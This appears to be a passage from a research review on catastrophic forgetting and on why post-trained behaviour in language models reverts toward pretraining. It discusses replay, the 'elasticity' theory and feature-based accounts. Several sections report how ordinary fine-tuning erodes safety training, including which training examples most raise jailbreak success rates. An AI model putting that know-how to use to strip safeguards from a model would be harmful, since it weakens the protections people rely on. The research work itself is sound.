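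This reversal did not appear in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model may not have reached the turning point. It was trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, whereas the reversal began at around 2,500 in the 1-billion-weight model.

Lack of capacity could explain some of this fragility, but not all of it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, made models less fragile without making them larger. Their main method looks for weights $\theta$ whose loss stays low even after the worst small change $\epsilon$:

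$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

At each step, the training program first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation per step. Among models with 60 million weights, those pretrained this way forgot less than ordinarily pretrained ones with the same pretraining loss. Fine-tuning moved their weights at least as far, but the curvature of the loss along the way was lower.

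Watts and colleagues then took an OLMo-2-1B model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and used the method only for the next 50 billion, or about 1% of the total. Its average benchmark score was 42.9, slightly below the 43.2 of a model with ordinary midtraining. But after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a dataset of mathematics problems, it forgot 31% less than the other model. It forgot 22% less after fine-tuning on another mathematics dataset and 35% less after general instructions, but no less after a dataset about music.

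How well a model keeps its pretraining therefore depends partly on how pretraining ended. This fits the classical theory, in which damage depends on the curvature of the loss and how far the weights move, not on which stage came first.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just produced. In supervised fine-tuning, the model usually imitates answers from people or another model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on three tasks. They used correct answers from a larger Llama model for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a common method, for reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's gain on the task it trained on and its average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

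| Model and task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
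| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to the on-policy data. Removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point made little difference in most cases, and a simpler reinforcement-learning method caused about as little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model wrote new answers to train on before each pass through the data.

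Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute this explanation. They repeated the worst case in the table, Llama trained on MMLU, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Supervised fine-tuning then matched the gain from reinforcement learning and did almost no damage elsewhere. On a tool-use task, similar changes lowered a Qwen model's score on the new task by 1.03 points but prevented a loss of 9.27 points on older abilities. Researchers often choose the settings that maximize the score on the new task, and Joshi and colleagues argue that this causes much of the forgetting.

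Researchers have shown that the gap between the methods can be much smaller than the table suggests, but perhaps not that it disappears. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, and reinforcement learning still kept more old ability at the same level of new skill. Harmon and colleagues, however, saw similar forgetting from both methods in released models.

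Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, whatever the training method. In their language models, this divergence explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting. They also tested the idea on a small image network trained to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. They could then work out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

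The size of the change doesn't fully explain forgetting, though. Chen and colleagues report that the link between forgetting and KL divergence doesn't always hold in their experiments. In a small study, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models changed by almost the same amount on another measure, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%.

Unfamiliar answers may do more harm because, according to the interference formula, interference grows with the error. The error is largest where the model is confident and the training text contradicts it. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found many such tokens in supervised data but few in text that the model had written itself. Leaving them out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting. This explanation also fits a result in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), where a Gemma model forgot much more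 than a Qwen model after both were trained on answers from a larger Qwen model.

### Does ordinary text act as replay?

Stage 3 data may act as unintended replay, since almost any later text rehearses the language a model learned in stage 1. If training on legal documents disturbs the model's grammar, the model will make errors on the next batch and training will correct them, but nothing in the documents will correct a weakened tendency to refuse requests. This hypothesis, called implicit replay, explains the asymmetry using only the classical rule.

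Some evidence is consistent with this. The large losses across languages in the *CapTrack* experiments would be expected if the new data was mostly English and so gave the other languages no practice. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 million weights that was trained on English text and then on either more English text or German. Replaying just 1% of the old data reduced forgetting in both cases, but the model needed more replay when the new text was German, presumably because new English text already gave it some practice on what it had learned from the old.

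No one seems to have tested the hypothesis directly. One could fine-tune copies of a chat model on different kinds of data, from English prose to strings of random symbols, while keeping the size of the weight change the same. If implicit replay causes the asymmetry, pretraining should lose its advantage over post-training as the data becomes less like language.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) come closest to testing this in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained Qwen3-32B on answers in which Claude applied a philosophy of impermanence, to make the model less likely to act in its own interest. The training worked but lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then trained it on unrelated instructions with answers that the original Qwen model had written. The science score recovered and the new behaviour faded, which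 resembles the asymmetry between pretraining and post-training. When they mixed the same kind of data in from the start, the model kept the new behaviour and most of its science score.

However, another Claude model's answers to the same prompts did not restore the science score, although they were ordinary language too. *Forgetting in Language Models* contains a similar result. Researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and tried to protect the model's general knowledge with pretraining text from Olmo 3. Ordinary next-token training on that text made forgetting worse, but penalizing changes to the model's predictions on the same text almost prevented it.

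Text from another source is therefore not reliable replay, even when it resembles pretraining data, because the model makes different prediction errors on it, and training corrects those errors. Implicit replay could still protect what nearly all text has in common, such as grammar. It is less likely to protect specialized knowledge, which most fine-tuning data doesn't contain.

### Survival without a return

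The deflationary view explains well why so much of pretraining survives. According to the classical theory, further training does little damage when the learning rate is low, the model has spare capacity, and the data is familiar. Changing those conditions can make a model forget its pretraining.

Most of these conditions can't explain why more of what stage 2 taught is lost, because stage 3 applies the same learning rate to one shared set of weights. The explanation has to be a condition that differs between the two kinds of learning. Implicit replay does, and it probably accounts for part of the gap, at least for basic language. Fragility may also differ, but Springer and colleagues and Watts and colleagues mainly measured how easily pretrained abilities are damaged, and did not set out to compare them with stage 2 behaviour.

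The view explains the return to pretrained behaviour less well. Replay preserves an ability, but that alone doesn't push a model back to how it behaved before stage 2. *Forget About It* (2025) reports that when a model learned one task and then another, such as mathematics followed by code or law, its score on the first fell to about the level of the base model. We would expect the same score if the model had simply lost everything the first round of fine-tuning added.

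Classical theory does predict a return when stage 3 data teaches the pretrained behaviour directly, which corresponds to a third target of +1 in the three-task example. The original Qwen model's answers did this because they showed how it behaved before the new training. Plain documents, such as the 5,000 news-style passages, may do something similar by training a chat model to continue text instead of replying to it. Conversations between a user and a helpful assistant don't generally teach pretrained behaviour, so a return after training on them would need another explanation.

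## Dataset size as an explanation: the elasticity theory

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models return to pretrained behaviour because pretraining uses far more text than post-training. They say any further training does far more damage to what the model learned from the smaller dataset than to what it learned from the larger one. They call the tendency to revert to the pretraining distribution "elasticity".

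Ji and colleagues won a best-paper award for the elasticity theory at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites it as the theoretical account of why safety training is shallow, and Tice and colleagues cite it as a reason to shape a model's dispositions during pretraining. Ji and colleagues' experiments show models losing fine-tuned behaviour quickly, but their main theorem describes a model trained on all the data at once, so it is a poor guide to training in stages.

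### Prediction as compression

The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. Arithmetic coding can turn any model that predicts text into such a program. It gives every possible text its own segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to the text's probability under the model. To store a text, the program writes down a binary number that falls in its segment, and shorter segments need more digits. A text with a probability of 1/1,024 takes about 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Anyone with the same model can recover the exact text from the number.

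The expected length of the code for a text with tokens $d_1, d_2, \dots$ is very nearly

$$\sum_t -\log_2 P(d_t \mid d_{<t}).$$

This is the usual training loss with the logarithm in base 2, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to one bit. A model that predicts a dataset better also compresses it better. Ji and colleagues therefore replace the loss with the compression rate, which is the compressed length divided by the original length.

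The theory uses a simplified language model in which every token is a 0 or a 1, so the possible responses form a tree. Each branch has a weight equal to the share of the dataset that follows it. The model learns these weights perfectly down to some depth and learns nothing below it. Larger models learn to a greater depth. If the model learns from several datasets, each branch's weight is the average of its weights in those datasets, with each dataset counted in proportion to its size.

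### The theorem and the spring analogy

The theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a smaller one $D_2$ (post-training) and a much smaller perturbation $D_3$ (stage 3). Write $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ for how many times larger the pretraining data is than the post-training data, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$ for the relative size of the perturbation. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be the compression rates on the first two datasets, adjusted for the number of possible responses so that they are comparable. As Ji and colleagues state it, both rates get worse as the perturbation grows, and

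$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the post-training set, compression should get worse about 10,000 times faster on the post-training data. A perturbation that costs 0.00001 bits per token on pretraining text would cost something like 0.1 bits on post-training text. For Olmo 3, where the ratio is about 130, the same cost on pretraining text would imply only about 0.0013 bits on post-training text.

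Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. Each spring's stiffness represents the size of a dataset, and its stretching represents the change in the divergence between the model's distribution and the dataset's. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both springs, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If one spring is 10,000 times stiffer, it stretches by a thousandth of a millimetre while the other stretches by a centimetre.

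### Resistance

The experiments tested two aspects of elasticity. The first is resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution. Ji and colleagues divided a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts, trained a Llama model on them in turn, and saved a checkpoint after each part. They collected the checkpoints' answers to new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. If the model resists moving away from pretraining, training it back toward an earlier checkpoint should produce a lower training loss than training it forward toward a later one.

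It did in all 27 comparisons, across three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. The size of the difference varied widely, as these four cases show.

| Model, data and checkpoints | Loss going back | Loss going forward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, general instructions (Alpaca), 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama2-7B, general instructions (Alpaca), 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| Llama2-13B, safety, 1 and 2 | 0.2419 | 0.2439 |
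| Llama2-7B, truthfulness, 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

The consistent direction is some evidence of a real effect, but that effect may not be resistance. The two losses come from different sets of answers, and the lowest possible loss on each set depends on how varied the answers are. A checkpoint that gives more predictable answers is easier to imitate, whichever direction the training goes. This could easily explain differences of less than 1%, like those in the last two rows.

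The later checkpoint had also passed through the earlier one's state during training, so returning to that state may be a case of savings, in which a model relearns something faster than it would learn something new. A fairer test would train the later checkpoint on answers that differ just as much from its own but that no earlier checkpoint would have given. If returning were still easier after controlling for how varied the answers are, resistance would be a more convincing explanation.

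### Rebound

The second aspect is rebound, in which a model that has been fine-tuned more reverts faster when it is later trained in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers. They then trained each model on 100 to 2,000 "negative" examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores declined faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as rebound followed by resistance once the model is close to its pretrained distribution.

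Rebound increased with model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining across TinyLlama checkpoints. On film reviews, it also appeared when the second round of training used preference tuning, and when the model was trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. The reversed experiment shows that rebound is not specific to good behaviour.

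The interference formula would explain part of this, the steep fall that levels off, without any pull from pretraining. A model that strongly favours positive reviews makes a large error on a negative one, so its steps are large at first and shrink as it learns. This doesn't explain why the models with the most positive training ended up lowest. Thousands of favourable reviews may also teach a model how film reviews are written, which helps it learn from unfavourable ones. Training on neutral reviews first would test this.

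The result is also a problem for the theory. In the spring analogy, more post-training data means a stiffer spring, so under the same force the model with 10,000 positive examples should have lost less than the one with 1,000, but it lost more. Ji and colleagues can reply that the model was pulled more strongly because it was further from its pretrained distribution. The pull then depends on distance as well as dataset size, however, and the theorem no longer determines the outcome.

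The effect of longer pretraining has a competing explanation. Springer and colleagues found that models pretrained for longer are more sensitive to any change in their weights, which would make them easier to push in either direction. The ratio $k$ doesn't depend on model size, and Ji and colleagues leave the connection between elasticity and scale to future work.

### A model trained on everything at once

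The theorem assumes a model trained on the union of $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$. A union has no order, so the theorem would give the same result if post-training came first and pretraining last. But order strongly affects how well real networks learn. The rotated-digit network of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, for example, did far better when trained on shuffled data than on one task after another.

A learner that kept an exact record of the evidence from each training stage could combine that evidence at the end. It would reach the same state whatever the order of the stages, and a dataset with more examples would rightly count for more. Elastic weight consolidation keeps an approximate record of this kind. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps none, so the size of the pretraining set affects it only through the pretrained weights.

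A simple calculation shows how far the theorem's model is from a real one. Suppose that responses to some harmful request are refusals 10% of the time in the pretraining data and 90% of the time in the post-training data. With the Olmo 3 ratio of 130, a model trained on the union would refuse

$$\frac{130 \times 10\% + 90\%}{131} \approx 10.6\%$$

of the time. Post-training would have almost no effect, so there would be almost nothing for stage 3 to undo. Real post-training can make a model refuse most such requests because it comes last.

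A defender of the theory could answer that chat models receive requests in a special format, which lets them learn one behaviour for conversations and another for web pages. That is probably true, but then the relevant ratio is between the amounts of chat-format data in pretraining and post-training. Pretraining contains little of it, so its size advantage would largely disappear.

The same reasoning limits how much harm stage 3 could do. Adding a dataset to a union can lower the probability of a response only by diluting the other data, and the proportional drop can't exceed the new dataset's share of the total. If a user fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 10 million tokens, that share would be less than two parts in a million. Yet in the chat models that Qi and colleagues tested, one pass through a harmless dataset reduced refusals by far more than that. The theorem gives only the ratio of the damage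 to two datasets, and a ratio of 10,000 is compatible with negligible damage to both.

### Which way the new data pushes

For their theorem, Ji and colleagues also assume that the probabilities of different responses in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. They assume the same parameters for all three datasets and treat the datasets as independent, so a response's frequency in one doesn't help predict its frequency in another. They name the choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation.

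Heavy-tailed distributions are common in language, but identical parameters are doubtful, because a set of refusals is much less varied than the web. Independence is a more serious problem. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities of each response in the three datasets, and define

$$c = \sum \frac{p_2\,p_3}{p_1},$$

summed over all responses. When $k$ is large and $l$ is small, adding the perturbation to the union changes the average code length, in units of natural logarithms, by about

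$$\frac{l}{k}(1-c)\ \text{on } D_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{l}{k^2}(1-c)\ \text{on } D_1.$$

The two changes differ in size by a factor of $k$, as the theorem states. This is because a model trained on a union made up almost entirely of pretraining data already fits that data nearly as well as possible, so a small shift barely affects that fit. The changes have opposite signs, so the fit to one dataset improves as the fit to the other worsens.

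Whether compression gets worse on the pretraining data or the post-training data depends on $c$. Suppose two possible responses, A and B, are equally common in pretraining, and post-training favours A 90% of the time. If stage 3 favours B 90% of the time, $c$ is 0.36, so compression gets worse on the post-training data and slightly better on the pretraining data. If stage 3 also favours A 90% of the time, $c$ is 1.64 and both effects reverse. As in the three-task example, the outcome depends on whether stage 3 moves the model in the same direction as stage 2 or the opposite one.

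For independent datasets, $c$ is at least 1, so a small perturbation should slightly help the post-training data. The published proof reaches a different conclusion partly because it drops a term for the larger dataset that is as big as the one it keeps, which reverses the sign. It also defines the adjusted rate as a constant minus the code length, so an increase means better compression, but the text describes it as worse.

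The project page at Peking University gives another version of the theorem that avoids these problems. It assumes that pretraining consists of three equal parts, one distributed like the post-training data and another like the perturbation. Compression then gets worse on the post-training data and improves on the pretraining data, at rates that differ by a factor of about $k$. This result is correct for a model trained on the union, and it fits the idea of a return better than the original. However, it relies on stage 3 data that resembles part of the pretraining data, so replay accounts for much of the effect that the theory attributes to dataset size.

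### Rebound without dataset size

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive rebound from the gradient step itself, which makes their account sequential from the start. Let $S$ be the probability that a model gives a response of the desired kind, such as a refusal. They split the change in $S$ during supervised fine-tuning into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current predictions. For responses of a single token that don't interfere with one another, the rebound force is

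$$-S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j b_j^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the share of each desired response among all desired ones, and $b_j$ is the same for the others.

If a model refuses 90% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of ten equally likely answers, the force is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$. If it instead has ten equally likely refusals, the force is only −0.08. Narrow training should therefore be easier to reverse. The formula includes neither dataset sizes nor the pretraining distribution, so it doesn't explain why a model would return to its pretrained behaviour in particular. The two forces are also parts of a single prediction error, and they cancel if the new data matches what the model already predicts.

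Huang and colleagues briefly trained three pretrained models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and used the resulting models as the baseline. They then trained the models on safe answers followed by unsafe ones, or on bad advice followed by good. The models quickly returned to the baseline in both cases, however long the first of these two stages had lasted. Models that had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence also lost their safety faster than models that had learned to refuse in ten styles, as the formula predicts.

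The narrower models also lost safety faster when the second round of training used harmless Alpaca data, which Huang and colleagues treat as unrelated to safety. But the baseline had come from training on Alpaca, so this round directly reinforced the baseline behavior. This replay may explain why the models returned to that behavior, though it wouldn't explain why the narrower models' refusals faded faster.

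They also tested whether a model keeps traces of safety training after its behaviour has returned to the baseline. One base model initially assigned the safe answers from that training an average log-probability of −1.376 per token. After 1,024 steps of safety training, followed by enough unsafe training to return its behaviour to the baseline, the figure was −1.041, which means the probability of a typical token had risen from about 25% to 35%. The unsafe training may account for part of the rise, but the trace was stronger when the safety training had been longer, and those models also relearned safe answers faster. A pull towards the pretraining distribution does not by itself explain this dependence on the model's history.

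### Which examples cause a return

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the training examples that cause rebound. They fine-tuned chat models on 3,000 examples from a harmless set of 15,000 instructions, choosing those with the largest gradients, those with gradients near the median, or a random sample. They then measured how often attacks got past each fine-tuned model's safeguards, and the KL divergence of its predictions from those of the pretrained model and the original chat model. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct were as follows:

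| Training examples | Successful attacks | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Near the median | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The original model's figure for attacks was 2.1%. A Llama model showed the same pattern. This is better evidence than a drop in safety scores that the model is returning towards its pretrained state, because the examples that moved it furthest from its chat behaviour also left it closest to the pretrained model.

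All three selections had the same number of examples, and training started from the same model each time, so dataset size can't explain the differences between them. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients were often tasks with short answers, such as classification, where a chat model would have written much more. The model's errors on these examples are large, so they should cause more interference. Terse answers may also be closer to pretraining text than to chat.

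Bach and colleagues got weaker results when they tried to confirm the direction of movement in the weights. In parts of the final layer, examples with large gradients aligned slightly better with the direction back to the pretrained weights than examples near the median (0.119 against 0.104 in one case, where 1 is perfect agreement). There was no difference in the middle layers.

Models do not always revert, and those of Tice and colleagues stayed roughly where stage 2 had left them. None of these experiments isolates the effect of dataset size. Ji and colleagues varied the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning separately, so each change also altered the total amount of training. Isolating the effect would require moving data between the stages while keeping the total fixed, as Feng and colleagues did.

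## Learning early: shared and specialized features

Feng and colleagues moved data between training stages in language models small enough to pretrain repeatedly. The models kept more of what they learned in stage 2 when some of the stage 2 data had already appeared in pretraining, even when the earlier exposure made no visible difference at the end of stage 2. The researchers suggest that early and late learning store the same material in different features of the network. This explanation needs no mechanism other than classical interference.

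### Moving data between the stages

In the main experiments, Feng and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens, nearly all from C4, a collection of web text. Stage 2 used MusicPile, a music corpus, and stage 3 used 200 million tokens from ChemPile, a chemistry corpus. They also tested three other sequences: music followed by FLAN (a set of instructions with answers), FLAN followed by chemistry, and FLAN followed by music.

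They varied $\lambda$, the share of the stage 2 dataset mixed into pretraining, from 0 to 1. Even at $\lambda = 1$, the largest music dataset (300 million tokens) appeared only once in pretraining and made up only about 3% of the pretraining data.

In the first experiment, each model trained on music in stage 2 until its loss on unseen music stopped improving. All the models then had nearly the same loss, whatever the value of $\lambda$, so a developer testing them just before release would have seen little difference. After the chemistry training, however, models with a higher $\lambda$ had a lower loss on music. This held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens.

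Models with a higher $\lambda$ had also seen more music in total, so the second experiment kept the total fixed. Every model saw each music token once, with a share $\lambda$ of the tokens in pretraining and the rest in stage 2. Models that saw more of the music in pretraining had a higher loss on music right after stage 2, but a lower loss after the chemistry training in stage 3.

Feng and colleagues conclude that splitting the data between the two stages gives the best retention. But they also report that retention improved consistently as $\lambda$ rose, which would favour $\lambda = 1$ and no stage 2, so the exact optimum is unclear. Either way, the usual practice of saving all the data for stage 2 gave the worst retention.

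Even with the total fixed, moving music into pretraining shortens stage 2 and mixes the music with general text, so the benefit could come from the mixing rather than the timing. Replaying general text in stage 2 partly tests this. In models with 1 billion weights, making general text 1% or 10% of stage 2 had little effect on how well they kept the music. But general text made up at least 97% of pretraining, far more than in these tests. A better control would use the same mixture of music and general text near the end of pretraining.

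The learning rate could also have affected the results, since with a low rate in stage 3 the model forgets less but also learns less chemistry. Feng and colleagues therefore tried many settings in both stages and compared the best combinations of old and new performance. Early exposure improved these combinations in all four sequences for models with 135 million weights.

The results were less uniform at 1 billion weights. Early exposure helped when stage 2 taught music or used Tulu 3, a modern mixture of instruction data. When FLAN was followed by chemistry, early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between remembering the instructions and learning chemistry. *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), an earlier account, described an improvement in this sequence, but the later paper does not. The evidence is therefore stronger for music than for following instructions.

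Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also improved retention of the music when used in stage 2. In models with 1 billion weights, it helped considerably even without early exposure, though it often made them worse at general text.

### Why dataset size is not enough

The elasticity theorem bases its prediction on the sizes of the three datasets and assumes a model trained on their union. In the experiment with a fixed total, the union was the same for every value of $\lambda$, so the theorem predicts the same loss on music for every model. The losses differed, so dataset size can't be the whole explanation.

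The model saw the same amount of music in a different stage, and the theorem gives no reason why the stage should matter. A defender of the theory could count music in stage 1 as part of the pretraining dataset, which is large and therefore well protected, but in the smallest case music was at most 0.3% of pretraining.

### Two ways to store the same answer

The two-weight network from earlier shows how timing could matter. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The input (1, 1), with a target of 1, stands for music, and (1, 0), with a target of 0, stands for both general text and chemistry. All three share the first weight, while the second affects only music.

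Suppose both weights are 0 after pretraining on general text. Training on music alone then raises each to 0.5. If something keeps the second weight fixed, the first has to make the whole change alone and rises to 1. If training instead mixes music with general text, the general text keeps the first weight at 0, and the second rises to 1.

| How the network learned music | Weights after stage 2 | Music output after stage 2 | Music output after stage 3 |
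|---|---|---|---|
| Late, second weight stuck | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Late, both weights free | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Early, mixed with general text | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks are perfect at music after stage 2. Training on chemistry then returns the first weight to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so one network loses all of what it learned about music, another loses half, and the third loses none.

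This follows from the ordinary interference formula. Chemistry has no overlap with anything stored in the second weight, because its input there is zero. It overlaps with the first weight, and learning music late has moved that weight away from the value chemistry needs, so the error is also large. Late learning also harms general text immediately, because the first two networks no longer output 0 for it.

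### Three kinds of feature

Feng and colleagues develop this idea in a linear network with two layers. In suitable coordinates, the network consists of separate channels from input to output, which they call features. Each feature has a strength, and each stage of training requires particular strengths. They distinguish three kinds:

- Invariant features need the same strength in all three stages. Basic grammar might be an example.
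- Inconsistent features are active in all three stages, but stage 2 needs a different strength from the other two. The word "sharp", for instance, has different likely continuations in writing about music and in writing about knives.
- Specialized features are active only on stage 2 data. A symbol that occurs only in musical scores might use one.

A feature's strength is the product of two weights, $a$ in one layer and $b$ in the other, so its output for an input $x$ is $abx$. If the required strength is $s$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(sx - abx)^2$, a gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ makes the changes

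$$\Delta a = \alpha\,(s-ab)\,x^2\,b, \qquad \Delta b = \alpha\,(s-ab)\,x^2\,a.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, neither can change, however large the error. A feature that is absent after pretraining therefore stays absent in stage 2, like the stuck weight in the table. $a$ and $b$ also don't change if $x$ is zero, so chemistry training leaves specialized features as they are.

Both results follow from the overlap. Within one feature, the overlap between an old input and a new one is

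$$(a^2+b^2)\,x_{\text{old}}\,x_{\text{new}},$$

which is zero if the feature is absent or if the new input doesn't activate it.

Pretraining starts with all the weights very small but nonzero. Stronger features grow first, so if pretraining stops early enough, the weakest are still close to zero. Without music in pretraining, the specialized features don't grow. If music makes up a fraction $m$ of the mixture and a specialized feature has strength $\beta$ in music, its effective strength in pretraining is $m\beta$. With $m = 0.05$ and $\beta = 10$, the effective strength is 0.5.

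Whether 0.5 is enough depends on the competing features. Suppose an inconsistent feature has a strength of 0.3 in general text and 3 in music. Its effective strength in the mixture is $0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 3 = 0.435$, which is less than 0.5, so the network learns the specialized feature first. A small share of music can therefore be enough if the specialized feature is strong.

Without early exposure, stage 2 can improve at music only by changing the inconsistent features. Stage 3 then changes them again to suit chemistry. With early exposure, specialized features hold at least part of the music knowledge, and training on chemistry doesn't affect them. The model also predicts that early exposure reduces the damage to performance on general text in stage 2, and Feng and colleagues found this in their experiments.

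This helps explain the asymmetry. Both kinds of learning go through the same stage 3, but pretraining can build new features, while post-training mostly has to adjust shared ones. If fitting the stage 3 data requires the shared features at about their pretrained strengths, the model will lose its post-training and move back towards its pretrained behaviour. If it requires other strengths, the model will lose its post-training without moving back.

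### Assumptions behind the result

The mathematics depends on strong assumptions. All three stages must use the same set of separate features, and pretraining must stop before the network learns the weaker ones. Absent features must start stage 2 at exactly zero. In a real network they would be small but nonzero, and could grow if stage 2 lasted long enough. Stage 3 must not activate the specialized features, and it must conflict with stage 2 on the inconsistent ones.

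The result depends mostly on the assumptions about stage 3. If the later data activated the specialized features and required different strengths, it would overwrite them too. Feng acknowledges that it is unclear how early exposure would fare when the data in stages 2 and 3 is closely related or conflicts. Training a chat model to comply with harmful requests would be such a case.

Two of the published assumptions also contradict each other. One requires $\beta$ to be less than half the gap between an inconsistent feature's strengths in stage 2 and in pretraining. If $\beta$ is 10, that gap must be more than 20, so the inconsistent feature has an effective strength of more than $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ in the mixture. But the other assumption requires the specialized feature, at 0.5, to be stronger than the inconsistent one. The same conflict arises for any mixing fraction.

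This seems repairable. The version in Feng's thesis omits the limit on $\beta$, and the conclusion still follows as long as stage 2 brings the features it can change close enough to their targets. The example with strengths of 0.3 and 3 breaks the limit but satisfies the other assumption.

A more serious problem is that the linear model predicts a benefit from early exposure right after stage 2, when the actual language models had nearly equal losses. In the same example, the network without early exposure lacks a feature of strength 10, which adds $10^2 = 100$ to its squared error on music. The network with early exposure never learned the inconsistent feature, which adds only $3^2 = 9$. The two-weight network fits the nearly equal losses better because either weight can produce the right answer. Real networks probably also have several ways to produce the same output.

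Feng describes the theory as "a mechanistic illustration" rather than a proof about modern language models. The experiments measured only losses, so they don't show that the models contain specialized features of this kind.

### Material that pretraining lacks

If the explanation is right, early exposure should help most when ordinary pretraining provides few suitable features. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports a result consistent with this for models with 160 million weights that learned to translate English into Japanese. Adding translated sentences to pretraining reduced the final translation loss by about 2% when 10% of the ordinary pretraining text was Japanese, and by about 5% when only 0.1% was Japanese.

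The main experiments in that paper used models with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 200 billion tokens. The researchers used three datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering music, chemistry and mathematical proofs. They mixed one dataset into each pretraining run, repeating it up to about 33 times so that it made up as much as 5% of the tokens, and then fine-tuned the model on the same dataset. Compared with fine-tuning alone, early exposure reduced the final loss by up to 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Models with early exposure also lost less of their ability on general text during fine-tuning, although both groups had been about equally good at it beforehand.

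*The Finetuner's Fallacy* offers a simpler explanation than specialized features. A model already trained on some music starts fine-tuning with a lower loss on it and needs less adjustment, so fine-tuning does less damage to what the model learned before. Stage 2 of the experiments by Feng and colleagues may likewise have changed the models with early exposure less, which would have left less for stage 3 to undo.

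The results don't settle which explanation is better. The paper had no later stage of unrelated training, so it measured how well models kept general knowledge but not how well they kept the music. Models with early exposure also saw the specialist data many more times.

Introducing the music data from the start of pretraining was not always best. When there were only 30 million tokens of music, repeating them throughout a long pretraining run led to overfitting, in which the model fits its training examples at the expense of performance on new ones. Introducing the music in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better.

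Feng and colleagues also looked for signs of the effect in a larger model, OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. They trained the released supervised fine-tuned version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured the change in loss on 50,000 examples from its earlier fine-tuning data. The model forgot less on familiar examples, meaning those the pretrained model already predicted well. Among examples with equal losses just before the chemistry training, it forgot about a quarter as much on familiar ones as on unfamiliar ones.

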